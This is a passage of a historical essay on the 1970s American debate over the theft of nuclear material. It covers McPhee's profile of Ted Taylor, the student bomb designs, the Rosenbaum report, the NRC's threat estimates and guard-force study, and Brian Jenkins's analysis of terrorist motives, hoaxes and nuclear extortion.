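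Very little of the underlying claim was new to specialists. The AEC had presented similar information over several years, Higinbotham wrote, "albeit in cool technical papers presented at professional meetings", which few people outside the profession had a reason to read. McPhee gave general readers a central character with a history and a bad conscience, and through him a reason to care how a fence was built. Higinbotham called the book a "magic combination" that appealed to lay readers and taught them painlessly. A Paris publisher also brought out a French translation, *La bombe chez vous* (MacPhee, 1975), whose title means "the bomb at your place" and whose subtitle refers to the nightmares of Professor Taylor.

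A profile persuades through its subject, and most of McPhee's readers could judge only whether Taylor seemed trustworthy. McPhee also got some details wrong. He wrote that a thousandth of a gram of plutonium dust in the lungs would kill anyone within hours or days. Nicoll objected that nobody had ever died of acute plutonium poisoning, and that animal studies put the lethal dose at a few thousandths of a gram for every kilogram of tissue. Nicoll argued that people living downwind of plutonium plants such as Hanford would have fared much worse if McPhee had been right. The error doesn't undermine the argument about theft, since a bomb kills by other means. But McPhee stated his mistakes as confidently as his facts, and Nicoll said the error made him wonder about the rest.

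### Higinbotham's doubt about motive

Higinbotham called *Nuclear theft* an excellent presentation of the problem and thought Taylor had largely refuted the idea that a dissident group could not make a weapon. He thought people could still argue about whether anyone would want to do it and what would happen if they did. He wrote that history was no guide here, and that everyone would agree that the likelihood was small and that the consequences of success could be very serious. He urged physicists in particular to consider the question.

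When a possible disaster is very large and very unlikely, its expected toll depends heavily on the probability assumed. Feld thought that a crude bomb in a city would kill thousands or tens of thousands of people at once. If it killed 10,000 and the chance of such an attack were one in a thousand each year, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, comparable with many industrial hazards that governments regulate. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be one death a century. In 1974 nobody had evidence to show which estimate was closer to the truth, and an expert in bomb design had no special authority on the question.

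Higinbotham did point to one piece of evidence, that no known terrorist had tried to steal from the AEC's plants. These plants had produced and handled large amounts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for the weapons programme, naval reactors and experimental reactors, and the stocks had been attractive targets "if anyone had wanted to divert". This evidence is stronger because the stocks were weakly guarded, so a serious attempt would have had a good chance of success. A senior figure in American physical protection told Bunn that, before 1973, the only reason the country had never lost a nuclear weapon was that no one had tried to take one.

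That argument deserves more weight than the book's admirers usually gave it, but it has two limits. The accounts were too imprecise to rule out a quiet theft by an insider, as the AEC had learned at Apollo. And the two decades without an attempt were a period when the government held most of the material and, until the end of the 1960s, international terrorism was rare. Mabry, who set out to judge whether theft was a credible possibility, found that assessing the threat was the most demanding part of his study and gave the least certain results, chiefly because motives are so hard to judge.

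### Could a small group build a bomb?

Some engineers and officials still doubted that a small group could build a bomb at all. Their best arguments were that Taylor had had colleagues, laboratories and test explosions to correct his mistakes, and that what looked simple to him might defeat a few amateurs in a rented building. A group would also need several kinds of skill, would have to work in secret with dangerous material while police across the country searched for it, and could not test what it had made. Governments with far greater resources had needed years. George Kistiakowsky, who had led the wartime work on the explosives for the first atomic bombs, told Granada's viewers that even a country that already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant would need a year or two of technical effort.

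Many nuclear engineers believed that plutonium from power reactors would not work in a bomb, because its mixture of isotopes differs from the one weapons programmes prefer. If they were right, recycling plutonium would put a lot of radioactive metal on the roads but very little bomb material.

Taylor answered that the doubters were thinking of military weapons. An army needs bombs that are light, dependable and of known power, which is largely why weapons programmes are expensive. A terrorist could accept a clumsy device of uncertain power, since even a poor result would be a catastrophe. He made a similar argument about plutonium from power reactors. Its mixture of isotopes would make the power of a crude bomb hard to predict, but even the lowest likely power could kill tens of thousands of people in some places. He noted that engineers who had never worked on weapons commonly believed otherwise.

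The people with relevant experience mostly sided with Taylor on this point. Feld, who had helped assemble the first atomic bombs, said that a crude version was "not all that difficult" once a group had the plutonium. Higinbotham agreed, and the AEC had conceded to GAO in 1973 that it could be done. Their agreement carries weight because they had different interests, and the AEC in particular gained nothing by admitting it. But they agreed only that a bomb could be built. The doubters' points about secrecy, mixed skills and untested work bear on how likely a given group was to succeed. No terrorist group has ever tested this, and one that was physically able to build a bomb might still fail nine times in ten or give up before it started.

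### The student designs

Early in 1975 the public television series *NOVA* tested the part of the claim that outsiders could examine. It broadcast GBH's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), written and produced by John Angier. The film investigated a question Taylor had raised in McPhee's book, how easily someone could design a bomb from unclassified information, by having a 20-year-old student design one.

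The exercise tested the claim that the knowledge was public. If an undergraduate could produce a credible design from open sources, then the work did not require Taylor's expertise, and the doubters lost part of their best argument. It did not test the rest of the case, because the student had no plutonium, built nothing and did not have to hide from anyone. Descriptions of the film tended to blur the difference between designing a bomb and building one. GBH's summary begins by saying that it is easy to build an atom bomb from unclassified materials, and explains only at the end that the programme was about design. A library catalogue credits the student with having "developed an atomic bomb" from readily available materials, although he had no access to plutonium, the essential one.

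Feld used a student's drawing in a statement that Taylor read out at the Granada recording in March 1976, because a heart attack had kept Feld away. The statement described a nightmare in which the mayor of Boston calls Feld in. Terrorists say they have planted a nuclear bomb in the city, and they have sent a crude diagram of it. The mayor has confirmed that 20 pounds of plutonium is missing from government stocks. Feld sees that the diagram resembles one that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew for fun about a year before, and he knows that the device would work. He advises the mayor to surrender.

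The nightmare closely resembles the Orlando case, except that here material is certainly missing. The drawing matters much less than the missing plutonium. A mayor with reliable records showing no loss could ignore even a good diagram, since someone could draw one from published material, but after a confirmed loss even a poor diagram would be frightening. Feld's story was therefore a better argument for accurate bookkeeping and strong guards than for restricting what students can read.

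The public could verify little, even when shown a design. Feld could say that the device would work because he had helped build the first atomic bombs, but his audience had to take his word for it. Later in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became briefly famous for another paper design, written under the supervision of the physicist Freeman Dyson, an old friend of Taylor's. Each new design repeated the demonstration for a larger audience but did not settle whether terrorists could build a bomb or would want to.

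### Teaching thieves or forcing repairs

Publicizing a security weakness informs potential thieves as well as the people who could fix it. In McPhee's book, Taylor discussed how one or a few clever people might make a nuclear weapon. Even if every fact in the book was already in print, someone could still object to publishing it, because scattered facts take time to find and many published claims about bombs are wrong. A former weapon designer who describes the problem to a general audience shows readers which claims to believe. He may also give the idea to someone who had never considered it.

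As long as engineers insisted that a small group could not build a bomb, Taylor would have persuaded few of them without giving details, but the more detail he gave, the more he might help a reader with bad intentions. The student designs raised the same difficulty. A test convincing enough to silence the doubters would have meant building something close to a homemade bomb, and the film-makers could hardly publish the drawing as proof.

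The book's own premises supported speaking out. If the knowledge was public and the main obstacle was getting the material, describing the danger would do little to help a thief, who still had to get past the guards, and it might give the public a reason to demand better guards. Private warnings had also been tried, but in 1973 most licensees were still working under the 1970 rules. Bunn wrote that in the AEC's early dealings with private companies, "logic was not sufficient to overcome complacency."

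Publishing the warnings was justified only if repairs followed. Until then, thieves would know as much about the weaknesses as officials did, and might act first. GAO had reduced that risk in 1973 by telling the AEC first and not naming the three plants it audited. Willrich and Taylor's draft gave the AEC a similar head start. McPhee's account, by contrast, drew its force from real places that he and Taylor had visited.

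The public's view of the warning depended a good deal on who retold it. Mabry opened his thesis with an invented newspaper report of a plutonium hijacking in Virginia, with a wounded guard and a ten-state police search. He said he was aiming for a middle ground between overzealous newspaper scenarios, with 20 bloodthirsty terrorists waving automatic weapons, and industry spokesmen "who would have one believe there is no threat". Willrich and Taylor had written for readers in that middle ground.

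No terrorist nuclear bomb followed, but that does not settle the dispute. Nicoll suggested that security had improved after books like McPhee's, and that the civilian nuclear industry never grew as expected. There would also have been no attack if no group had ever wanted to try, or if the books had taught a few people something they never managed to use. The effect on officials is easier to trace, though it is hard to separate from other pressures. Congress was already receiving GAO's reports, the AEC had proposed stricter rules before any of this appeared, and India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. The change in public attention is clearer. By November 1974, Higinbotham wrote, safeguards had replaced reactor safety in the public eye as the subject that the industry, its opponents and government officials were examining.

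## The Rosenbaum report and the size of the threat, 1974 to 1976

In 1973 companies complained that the AEC expected them to spend heavily against a threat it had not defined. In April 1974 a study for the AEC by David Rosenbaum and his co-authors defined the threat as an attack on a plant by fifteen highly trained men, three of whom might already work there. Nearly two years later the rules still required only two armed guards. In the meantime officials and their critics argued over how many attackers a plant should be ready for, and whether the company or the government should supply the guards.

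### A report the AEC had paid for

The *Special Safeguards Study*, usually called the Rosenbaum report, was written under contract to the AEC and is dated 29 April 1974, three weeks after Willrich and Taylor's book came out. The AEC had just tightened its rules for licensees, but the report found even the new rules inadequate and called for immediate steps to "greatly strengthen" the protection of nuclear material. According to Mabry's summary, the report considered the risk of theft unacceptable.

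The AEC could not dismiss the Rosenbaum report as easily as Willrich and Taylor's book. Willrich and Taylor were private authors writing for a foundation, but Rosenbaum's team had worked for the AEC itself, whose rules the report criticised.

On 30 April, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut put the report in the *Congressional Record*, the printed proceedings of Congress, where reporters and campaigners could read and quote it. Senators can do this without asking the agency concerned.

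Ribicoff also belonged to the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), which on 27 June reported to the Senate on a bill to divide the AEC into a research agency and a safety regulator. In September the AEC asked Congress for extra money, partly to protect shipments better. On 11 October President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC. Mabry thought the critical studies of 1973 and 1974 did much to bring the law about, though he noted that committees in both houses had been looking into the AEC for some time.

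The Act gave regulation to the NRC, and research and the weapons programme to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Congress also created a safeguards office inside the NRC and told its director to find out whether the office needed a security force of its own.

Ribicoff kept pursuing the subject, and he and two other senators later requested the OTA report on proliferation. Early in 1976 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that Ribicoff's investigation was among the things troubling John Pastore, who had championed nuclear power in the Senate for two decades. Nader opposed the industry and hoped Pastore would turn against it, so his account of Pastore's state of mind deserves some caution.

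### Estimating an attack that had never happened

Rosenbaum's team called a force of fifteen men the "maximum credible threat", the largest attack planners should take seriously. The figure is an upper limit and does not show how often such an attack might happen or whether any existing group could mount one.

The NRC made its own estimate for the study that Congress had ordered. Its staff reviewed 19 earlier studies and held nine interviews with analysts from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and state and local police. In a draft summary, which leaked in January 1976, they reported a consensus that an outside group would probably number about six to eight people and very likely no more than twelve. For a threat from inside a plant, they assumed two or three employees acting together. These figures became public through two scientists at the Natural Resources Defense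 Council (NRDC), the environmental group that opposed plutonium fuel. Tamplin and Cochran (1976) quoted the draft to a House committee that February in *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment*.

Six to eight is the size of a likely group, while Rosenbaum's fifteen is the worst case. The NRC staff's upper figures, twelve outsiders and three insiders, also add up to fifteen, although the staff estimated the two groups separately and Rosenbaum's team imagined all fifteen people in one attack. This agreement is weaker support for the number than it seems, because the specialists whom the NRC consulted in 1975 probably knew Rosenbaum's figure, and some may simply have thought it reasonable.

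Nobody could test any of these figures against experience. The AEC, and later ERDA, kept a list of violent acts and threats against American nuclear sites and related offices. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of OTA's 1977 report, breaks down the list's 288 entries for 1969 to 1975 into 240 bomb threats, 14 bombings or attempted bombings, 22 cases of arson or suspicious fire, and 12 forced entries or other breaches of security. The list omitted a case of reactor sabotage that did considerable damage on site, and a 1971 incident in which an intruder reportedly wounded a night watchman at the Vermont Yankee reactor. But OTA found no evidence that a criminal or terrorist group had ever tried to get plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

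Tamplin and Cochran gave Congress a count from the same years, including 99 threats and acts of violence against licensed sites, as a reason for urgent action. The total is a poor measure of the risk of armed theft, because five in six of the cases on OTA's list were bomb threats, which one person can make by telephone.

The analysts therefore had to reason from other crimes, few of which resembled a raid on a guarded plant. A CIA breakdown of 913 international terrorist incidents since 1968 included 375 bombings, 95 armed assaults or ambushes, and 31 cases in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. A bombing may need only one or two people. The assaults and sieges are closer to a plant raid, but the attackers at an embassy or an airport did not have to open a vault and drive away with its contents.

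Fifteen could seem too high because individuals or small groups had carried out nearly all the known nuclear incidents. A larger group also has more members who might talk, and it has to train together without attracting attention. The argument for a higher number was that attackers would adapt. A group that knew a plant had two guards would not need twelve men, but a group that learned its guards could defeat eight attackers might recruit twelve. Interviews with the police were also an imperfect guide, because analysts know mainly the groups they have been watching. OTA observed that the authorities had failed to detect most new terrorist groups before their first attack.

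A regulator has to choose the attacking force that a site must be able to defeat, including its numbers, arms and inside help. This is called the site's design basis threat, and even a perfect estimate of what attackers could do would not have settled the choice. The lowest level that the NRC was considering for a future plutonium industry was a single employee or three outsiders. When it began to review existing plants in January 1976, it applied much the same standard. Plants had to be able to defeat three well-trained outsiders who carried weapons that anyone could buy legally and might have help from one insider. A group of three was half the size of the smallest group that the NRC's own sources thought likely.

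### What each attacker cost

A post staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. That requires more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five once a company allows for holidays and illness.

Suppose a plant needs one guard on duty for every outside attacker. It would employ about 15 guards against three attackers, about 40 against eight, and about 60 against twelve. Real plants do not follow this rule, since a strong wall can replace some guards, but the payroll still rises with the number of attackers a plant must prepare for. A company might therefore accept that fifteen attackers were possible and still oppose a rule that made it prepare for them.

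The weapons that attackers are assumed to have mainly affect the cost of buildings and vehicles. A wall that holds up men with hand tools may not delay men with high explosives for long. Guarding against insiders adds other expenses. To stop one dishonest employee, a plant can search people at the exits and keep anyone from being alone with the material. If several employees might conspire, or one of them might be a guard, the company also has to know much more about the people it hires, which raised objections about civil liberties as well as money.

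### The Builder memorandum

On 19 January 1976 Carl Builder, the director of the NRC's safeguards division, wrote in an internal memorandum that he was "not in a position to judge" whether safeguards at the plants already operating were adequate. He was concerned that "some or even many" of the plants might not withstand the lowest threat under consideration, a single employee or three outsiders.

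The NRDC obtained the memorandum late that month, together with the draft summary of threat estimates. Tamplin, a biophysicist who had worked at an AEC laboratory, and Cochran, a nuclear physicist, told Congress that the head of the NRC's safeguards programme doubted that the plants could stop even a small theft. This slightly overstated what Builder had written, which was that he did not know and was worried. Builder's admission was still damaging, because the plants already held material that could be used in a bomb, and the official responsible for their safeguards could not say whether they would stop three people.

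The NRDC petitioned the NRC for emergency action. It urged the agency to consider putting the US Marshals Service, a federal police force, in charge of security at the licensed plants. It also proposed halting all shipments of the material except those essential to national defence.

The petitioners opposed plutonium fuel altogether and doubted that any acceptable system could protect a plutonium industry, so readers had reason to discount their description of existing security as "totally inadequate". But much of their evidence came from the government or from people who had worked for it. In October 1975 the Marshals Service reported to the NRC on private guards at nuclear sites, after visiting some of them, and wrote that "too often the image has little substance behind it". The service also had an interest, because it was a candidate for the guard work. Charles Brennan, a former assistant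 director of the FBI and another NRC consultant, told a news magazine that the safeguards were a joke and that companies cared mostly about saving money.

While the petition was before the NRC, Barbara Newman of National Public Radio found that workers who handled bomb-grade uranium at the plant in Erwin, Tennessee, were on an "honor system". Nobody searched them when they left the area where the company kept the uranium. Erwin also had an unexplained shortage like the one at Apollo. Because the company did not search its workers, it could not rule out that one of them had carried some of the uranium home.

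### The defence of two guards

On 13 February 1976 the NRC's safeguards staff met the NRDC in public. By Tamplin and Cochran's account, the staff maintained that two guards with pistols and shotguns were adequate, saying they could overcome two attackers and hold off as many as ten until help arrived. The staff also expected attackers to have only small weapons such as pistols, and asked whether the NRDC had any evidence that they would be better armed. Cochran replied that Patty Hearst had been. Hearst, a newspaper heiress, had been photographed with a rifle during a 1974 bank robbery, after a small radical group kidnapped her.

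The staff then asked the NRDC not to release the transcript, because it revealed how they judged whether a plant was secure. The commissioners decided to release it anyway. The NRDC gave 17 pages of it to Congress, so Congress had more than the NRDC's word for what was said.

Guards do not have to defeat attackers if they can delay them until the police come, and a well-built vault lengthens the delay. But the staff's argument depended on the police arriving quickly, in sufficient numbers and at the right place. In GAO's 1972 test, the police went to the wrong place. The argument also assumed that both guards were honest. If one was helping the thieves, only the other would be left to resist them.

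Shipments were even harder to defend, because a truck crosses empty country and many police districts. Where a truck's crew could not reach the police by radio-telephone, an NRC official recommended citizens' band radios, the short-range sets that many truck drivers used. Tamplin and Cochran objected that anyone could easily jam these radios.

The NRC adopted neither emergency measure. In August 1976 private guards still protected the plants, companies still shipped the material, and no federal force had authority to escort it.

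The agency did act on the underlying complaint. In March ERDA joined a review that the NRC had begun in January, covering 15 licensed sites with significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The reviewers judged eight of them able to withstand both the single insider and the three outsiders. They did not clear the other seven, so Builder's "some or even many" was about right. The NRDC did not obtain his memorandum until late January, so its petition probably did not cause the review, though it may have made the results harder to shelve.

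The NRC then told these sites to begin upgrading their security against two or more insiders working with several outsiders, who might carry automatic rifles, high explosives and recoilless rifles, portable weapons that can fire anti-tank shells. Some employees would also need full background investigations. By 1977 the NRC had dropped the assumption about pistols that its staff had defended in February 1976, and it was planning for insiders and outsiders in a single attack, as Rosenbaum's team had done. General rules matching these requirements took several more years.

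### Should the government supply the guards?

In 1974 Congress asked whether the NRC needed a security force, and it received the answer almost two years later. The idea was attractive because the NRC had to rely on private companies to protect their own material, while, as Mabry pointed out, the military and ERDA could use federal personnel. GAO had shown that some companies did this badly, and a company that paid for its own guards had a reason to hire few and train them little.

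The NRC's *Security Agency Study*, which chairman Marcus Rowden sent to Congress in August 1976, recommended against a federal guard force. The NRC's staff concluded that federal guards would be no more effective than private ones, as long as the NRC made sure the private guards were properly qualified, trained and certified.

To reach this conclusion, the staff compared the two kinds of guard on 16 criteria, including fitness, alertness, weapons, powers of arrest and workforce stability. They found no significant difference on 13. The other three were obedience to requirements, control during a crisis, and fit with a plant's normal operations, and on balance these favoured private guards. In an emergency, for example, a plant manager and a federal commander might each believe he was in charge. The staff did not think this gave either kind of guard a clear overall advantage.

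The size of the guard force was a larger obstacle. The NRC had about 2,250 employees. Its staff expected that within ten years or so the industry might have 150 reactors and 10 plants making or reprocessing fuel, which could require some 6,000 guards and 1,000 people to administer them. Most NRC employees would have been guards. Spread evenly, the guards would have numbered 37 or 38 a site, with seven or eight on duty at a time. The NRC would also have been judging its own work, a problem Congress had just tried to end by abolishing the AEC.

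The staff also raised a constitutional objection. Federal police power had traditionally covered federal crimes and federal property, and protecting private plants would extend it into matters that belonged to the states. The army could not do the job instead, because a nineteenth-century law barred it from civil law enforcement unless Congress allowed it.

The strongest arguments for federal guards concerned weapons and legal powers. Private guards could not use automatic rifles such as the M-16 without a new federal law, and those escorting a truck had to comply with the gun laws of every state they crossed. A federal officer could arrest someone he reasonably believed had committed a serious crime, while a private guard's arrest was unlawful if no such crime had taken place. A federal guard was perhaps also less likely to hesitate before shooting, since the courts might protect him from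 lawsuits. The staff answered that Congress could change the law for private guards as easily as it could create federal ones, and that the right to use deadly force was in practice almost the same for both. Either kind of guard could shoot in virtually any theft in which the thieves used or threatened violence against him.

The staff made an exception for shipments. If Congress would not let private escorts carry the weapons they needed, the staff preferred to enlarge ERDA's existing transport guard force, which already protected government material. Guarding all commercial shipments would take fewer than 500 people.

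The staff had thus compared a hypothetical federal guard with an equally hypothetical private one. Because they assumed that the NRC could impose the same training, fitness and weapons requirements on both, they were bound to find little difference. But people had proposed a federal force because they doubted that regulators would impose such standards on private companies, and the comparison did not address that doubt. The staff cautioned that they had not tried to determine whether existing safeguards were adequate or whether plants needed more guards. The NRC left those questions, and the number of attackers that plants should prepare for, to its other reviews.

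The staff were more sceptical about guards than either side of the argument. They considered barriers and alarms more predictable, and saw no ready way to keep guards alert through years without incident. They also found no way for the NRC or a company to ensure that substantial help would reach a plant within a few minutes of an alarm. They rejected special response teams from the Defense Department, the FBI, the Marshals Service and others because the work would distort those agencies' main duties. A plant therefore had to be able to hold out until the local police arrived in strength. Six months earlier, their colleagues had relied on outside help to defend the rule of two guards.

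Security now depended on enforcement, for which the NRC would need more inspectors. The staff estimated that doubling the rate of inspection would cost about $1 million a year at the industry's current size, and might cost $4 million by 1985. The guards would cost far more. At an assumed $15,000 a year each, 6,000 guards would cost $90 million a year, which the NRC recommended that the companies pay. More frequent inspections would help only if inspectors applied a stricter standard than they had in June 1972, when they passed the plant with the thin steel shed.

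## Would terrorists want a bomb? Jenkins on motive, extortion and hoaxes, 1975 to 1979

The debate over guards assumed that someone might try to steal nuclear material, and Brian Jenkins, a RAND analyst, asked whether anyone would want to. He gave an early answer in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975), presented that November to the California State Assembly's Committee on Energy and Diminishing Materials, and returned to the question in 1976, 1977 and 1979. He thought that setting off a nuclear bomb was among the least likely things terrorists would do. He still wanted stronger safeguards and agreed that someone outside government could probably build a crude bomb, and people often list him with those who raised the alarm.

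### Why terrorists had killed so few people

Most terrorist groups of the 1970s were small and used violence to get noticed. Their attacks frightened people, and the fear brought publicity, which gave the groups some political leverage. This did not require thousands of deaths. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, a speech to an arms control conference in Washington, Jenkins (1977) said, "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." Miller, in *Catastrophe Update*, dates the line to 1975, when none of the best-known groups had killed in large numbers.

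A massacre also carried risks for the group. It might disgust the people the group claimed to speak for, and it would give the government public approval for a massive crackdown. Members who thought it a mistake might betray the rest. Jenkins (1979), in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, added that the groups with enough money, expertise and discipline for a nuclear plot were also the ones most likely to weigh these consequences.

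Jenkins's evidence was that terrorists had killed far fewer people than they could have with ordinary explosives. Using RAND's figures, OTA reported in *The Non-State Adversary* that no terrorist incident in the previous 50 years had killed more than 150 people, and that incidents with more than 20 deaths were rare. Terrorist attacks are public, so outsiders could check this part of the argument, but they could not check Taylor's claims about bombs.

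In 1978 a fire in an Iranian theatre, apparently arson, killed more than 400 people, and an explosion in a Beirut apartment building killed 121. Jenkins cautioned that the explosion might have been an accident and that the details of the fire were unclear. Nobody claimed the fire, which suggested to him that groups still did not want credit for mass murder. But he saw a possible trend toward deadlier attacks in these cases and in several attempts to shoot down airliners, and he thought the 1980s might bring occasional attacks with several hundred dead. His estimate for a small, crude nuclear bomb in the densest part of New York was far higher, with the blast alone possibly killing 10,000 to 20,000 people.

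Terrorists who wanted the fear that came with the word "nuclear" could get it more easily by seizing a reactor, attacking a plant without much hope of success, or falsely claiming to have a bomb than by building one. Jenkins thought that a well-publicised hoax could be as alarming as a real weapon if the public had no way to tell the difference. He also considered the deliberate spreading of radioactive material unlikely, because many victims would fall ill years later and the group could not stop the harm even after it had won. Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, expected hoaxes and minor incidents to cause more inconvenience and political trouble than danger.

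### Reading the record of incidents

Most of the 288 entries on the government's list of incidents at American nuclear sites from 1969 to 1975 were bomb threats. Jenkins considered only four entries serious, and those only as damage to property: two fires, a bombing, and the removal of a minute amount of plutonium, possibly by an employee. Many of the fires on the list were in university laboratories or in office buildings where the AEC rented space. The known or suspected culprits were disgruntled employees, petty thieves, opponents of nuclear energy, mentally disturbed people and perhaps a few political extremists. Jenkins remarked that an electricity company or a supermarket chain fared no better.

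More serious incidents had happened abroad. Terrorists in Argentina briefly seized a reactor under construction, saboteurs in France did costly damage, and someone planted a 40-pound bomb next to a reactor in Sweden. In Austria, a man with a history of mental illness contaminated several railway coaches with radioactive material. The best-organised case was a smuggling ring in India that dealt in low-enriched uranium and had contacts in at least three countries. Yet Jenkins, like OTA, knew of no group in any country that had tried to get material for a nuclear bomb.

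Jenkins disagreed with critics of the industry who saw these incidents as steps toward larger ones, and denied that there was any "inexorable linear progression." He argued that a bigger industry would attract more bomb threats, theft and vandalism, as any bigger industry does, and that the increase would not show that a nuclear explosion was getting closer. Terrorists had mostly avoided well-guarded targets and relied on submachine guns and dynamite. Stealing plutonium and making a weapon from it would be a different undertaking, and he could not see what purpose it would serve them.

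If the small incidents do not lead to a catastrophe, as Jenkins argued, their mildness also cannot show that one is unlikely. He accepted this, saying that a group might discuss the idea and begin work without giving any sign, and that the authorities might first hear of the plan when it was carried out.

OTA reached almost the same conclusions in 1977. Some sentences in *The Non-State Adversary* match the speech Jenkins gave that May nearly word for word, and the chapter took its yearly totals of terrorist attacks and deaths from RAND. OTA's staff and advisers evidently found his reasoning sound, but their agreement adds less support than an independent study would.

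OTA considered the past "an uncertain predictor" because the record came from a period with few reactors, plutonium recycle might give attackers a number of highly visible targets, and violence in general was increasing. It also worried about countries with frequent coups and guerrilla wars, where soldiers might one day fight over a reprocessing plant and its stock of separated plutonium. Such countries might lack the money to guard their new plants properly.

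### Criminals and lone individuals

Analysts also considered whether criminals might steal nuclear material. The writer L. Douglas DeNike suggested in 1974 that organised crime might use plutonium to make the federal government leave its businesses alone, threatening the loss of Washington if it refused. In a 1975 study, the MITRE Corporation thought that criminals would steal nuclear material for another party if the price were high enough. Everyone whose views OTA reviewed agreed that organised crime had the resources to steal it.

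Jenkins thought organised crime would not want to commit a nuclear theft. In a 1975 paper quoted in *The Non-State Adversary*, he described it as "a conservative, service-oriented industry". It sold gambling, prostitution and narcotics to willing customers and earned steady profits as long as the public tolerated it. American crime organisations avoided even kidnappings for huge ransoms, because these made people angry. A nuclear theft would set the whole government against them, and Jenkins expected the authorities to treat it as a threat to national security, not just a loss of property.

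The prediction depended on the absence of ordinary trade in the material. If plutonium became a common fuel with a worldwide market, organised crime might broker stolen supplies without stealing anything itself, and OTA could not see how such a market would stay separate for long from a market in bomb material. Commissioner Larson had predicted a similar black market in 1969. Jenkins's reassurance about criminals was therefore weakest if plutonium became a common fuel, as the nuclear industry planned.

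Jenkins thought people with severe mental disorders were the most likely to use a bomb if they somehow got one, since they had been behind many known schemes of mass murder, but the least able to get one. *The Non-State Adversary* allows for the rare exception of a disturbed person with technical knowledge, the will to destroy and access to nuclear material.

### The trouble with nuclear blackmail

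Extortion seemed a better use for a bomb than detonating it, and the government had already faced such a threat. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter that demanded $200,000 and threatened to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston. According to Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, officials told William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, to assemble a team and search for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) recounted that the scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and that the team had no power drills to install radiation detectors in its rented vans. The threat was a hoax, like the Orlando letter of 1970, but the confusion appalled President Ford, who took office that August. On 18 November the AEC made its Nevada office responsible for finding lost or stolen weapons and material and for responding to nuclear bomb threats.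 The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose members kept their jobs at the weapons laboratories and came together for exercises and emergencies. The government kept NEST secret until 1977, when officials accepted that it would have to work with local police and politicians.

An extortionist has to make the threat believable. The FBI studied the threat letter and its writer, and ERDA studied the technical claims and checked whether any material was missing. Officials usually began by trying to rule the threat out. *The Non-State Adversary* points out that even perfect American records could not rule a threat out, because the material might have come from another country. Between 1970 and 1976 the government dealt with 38 nuclear hoaxes and judged none of the threats credible, but it could not always be sure immediately.

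In 1975 someone threatened to explode a bomb in New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing. An official assessment said that whoever made it clearly had "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". The FBI left a fake ransom at the drop site, but nobody collected it and the writer was not heard from again. That November, two weeks before Jenkins testified in California, the head of the Union Oil company received a letter from someone calling himself "Fision", who claimed to have hidden a 20-kiloton device on company property around Los Angeles. Jenkins put the Hiroshima bomb at 13 kilotons. NEST searched the properties and found nothing, and the letter writer went to prison.

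Blackmailers whose threat was believed would still have to decide what to demand. Jenkins doubted that terrorists could turn an enormous capacity for destruction into an equally large political gain. No government would agree to abolish itself or hand over more nuclear weapons to people who had shown that they had one. If terrorists extorted a homeland, the victim could retaliate against its territory and population. Billions of dollars would be hard to collect even if a government were willing to pay.

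Smaller demands would be easier to grant, but Jenkins thought it disproportionate to threaten thousands of lives to free a handful of prisoners. A group could often make the same demand with an aeroplane full of hostages. He thought a nuclear threat might appeal to groups whose comrades were still in prison because governments had refused to give in to hijackers and kidnappers. Such a group might also ask for several million dollars to cover the cost of the bomb, and perhaps for humiliating gestures such as a televised speech by a political leader.

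Large demands were harder still, because terrorists who wanted a government to change its policy would have to keep up the threat for as long as they wanted the new policy to last. All that time, someone might find the bomb or betray them. If they kept the bomb after the government agreed, they could make another demand the next day, and the government would have gained nothing by yielding. But once they surrendered it, the government could go back on its promise. An ordinary kidnapper avoids much of this difficulty because he can release the hostage after he has the money and a safe place to go.

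A modest demand for cash therefore suits nuclear blackmail better than a grand political one. The $200,000 demanded from Boston comes to $20 a life for a bomb that might kill 10,000 people. Even if officials thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that the bomb was real, paying would cost $20,000 for each death they could expect to prevent, provided the blackmailer kept his word. The main argument against paying is that it would encourage other people to send threats. Jenkins expected a real incident to set off a wave of hoaxes, at a time when governments would be more reluctant to dismiss a threat as a bluff.

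Blair and Brewer, two researchers at Yale, were less confident that blackmail would fail. In *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (1977), they argued that officials might give in to terrorists whose nuclear capability was "even remotely plausible". Jenkins also doubted that governments would find it easy to refuse. When governments had refused to negotiate in earlier sieges and hostages had died, the public had often blamed the government as much as the terrorists. In a credible nuclear case, he wrote, officials might have to consider limited concessions, if only to gain time and learn more about the group. But he thought the blackmailers would struggle to gain anything lasting, even though their threat would still cause panic in a city.

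OTA found that nobody had studied these questions systematically. It found only speculation in the published work, most of it about how terrorists would carry out a nuclear act and very little about how they could use it to bring about large and permanent political change. The government therefore had a search team before anyone had worked out in detail what a nuclear blackmailer might sensibly want.

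The first extortion attempt with real nuclear material came in January 1979, with a demand for $100,000. The manager of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter outside his office with a vial of an unknown substance. The writer claimed to have taken more than 66 kg of low-enriched uranium, and the company confirmed that it was missing. He could not have made a bomb from it, so he relied on the threat of bad publicity, saying he would send more vials to antinuclear groups and the press. Investigators inferred from the letter that he had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. They soon arrested an employee, who led them to the stolen cans in a nearby field. The case fits Jenkins's expectation that people would exploit nuclear fear without a weapon, but it also showed that a worker with no technical training could remove a large quantity of uranium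 from a licensed plant.

### Why motives might change

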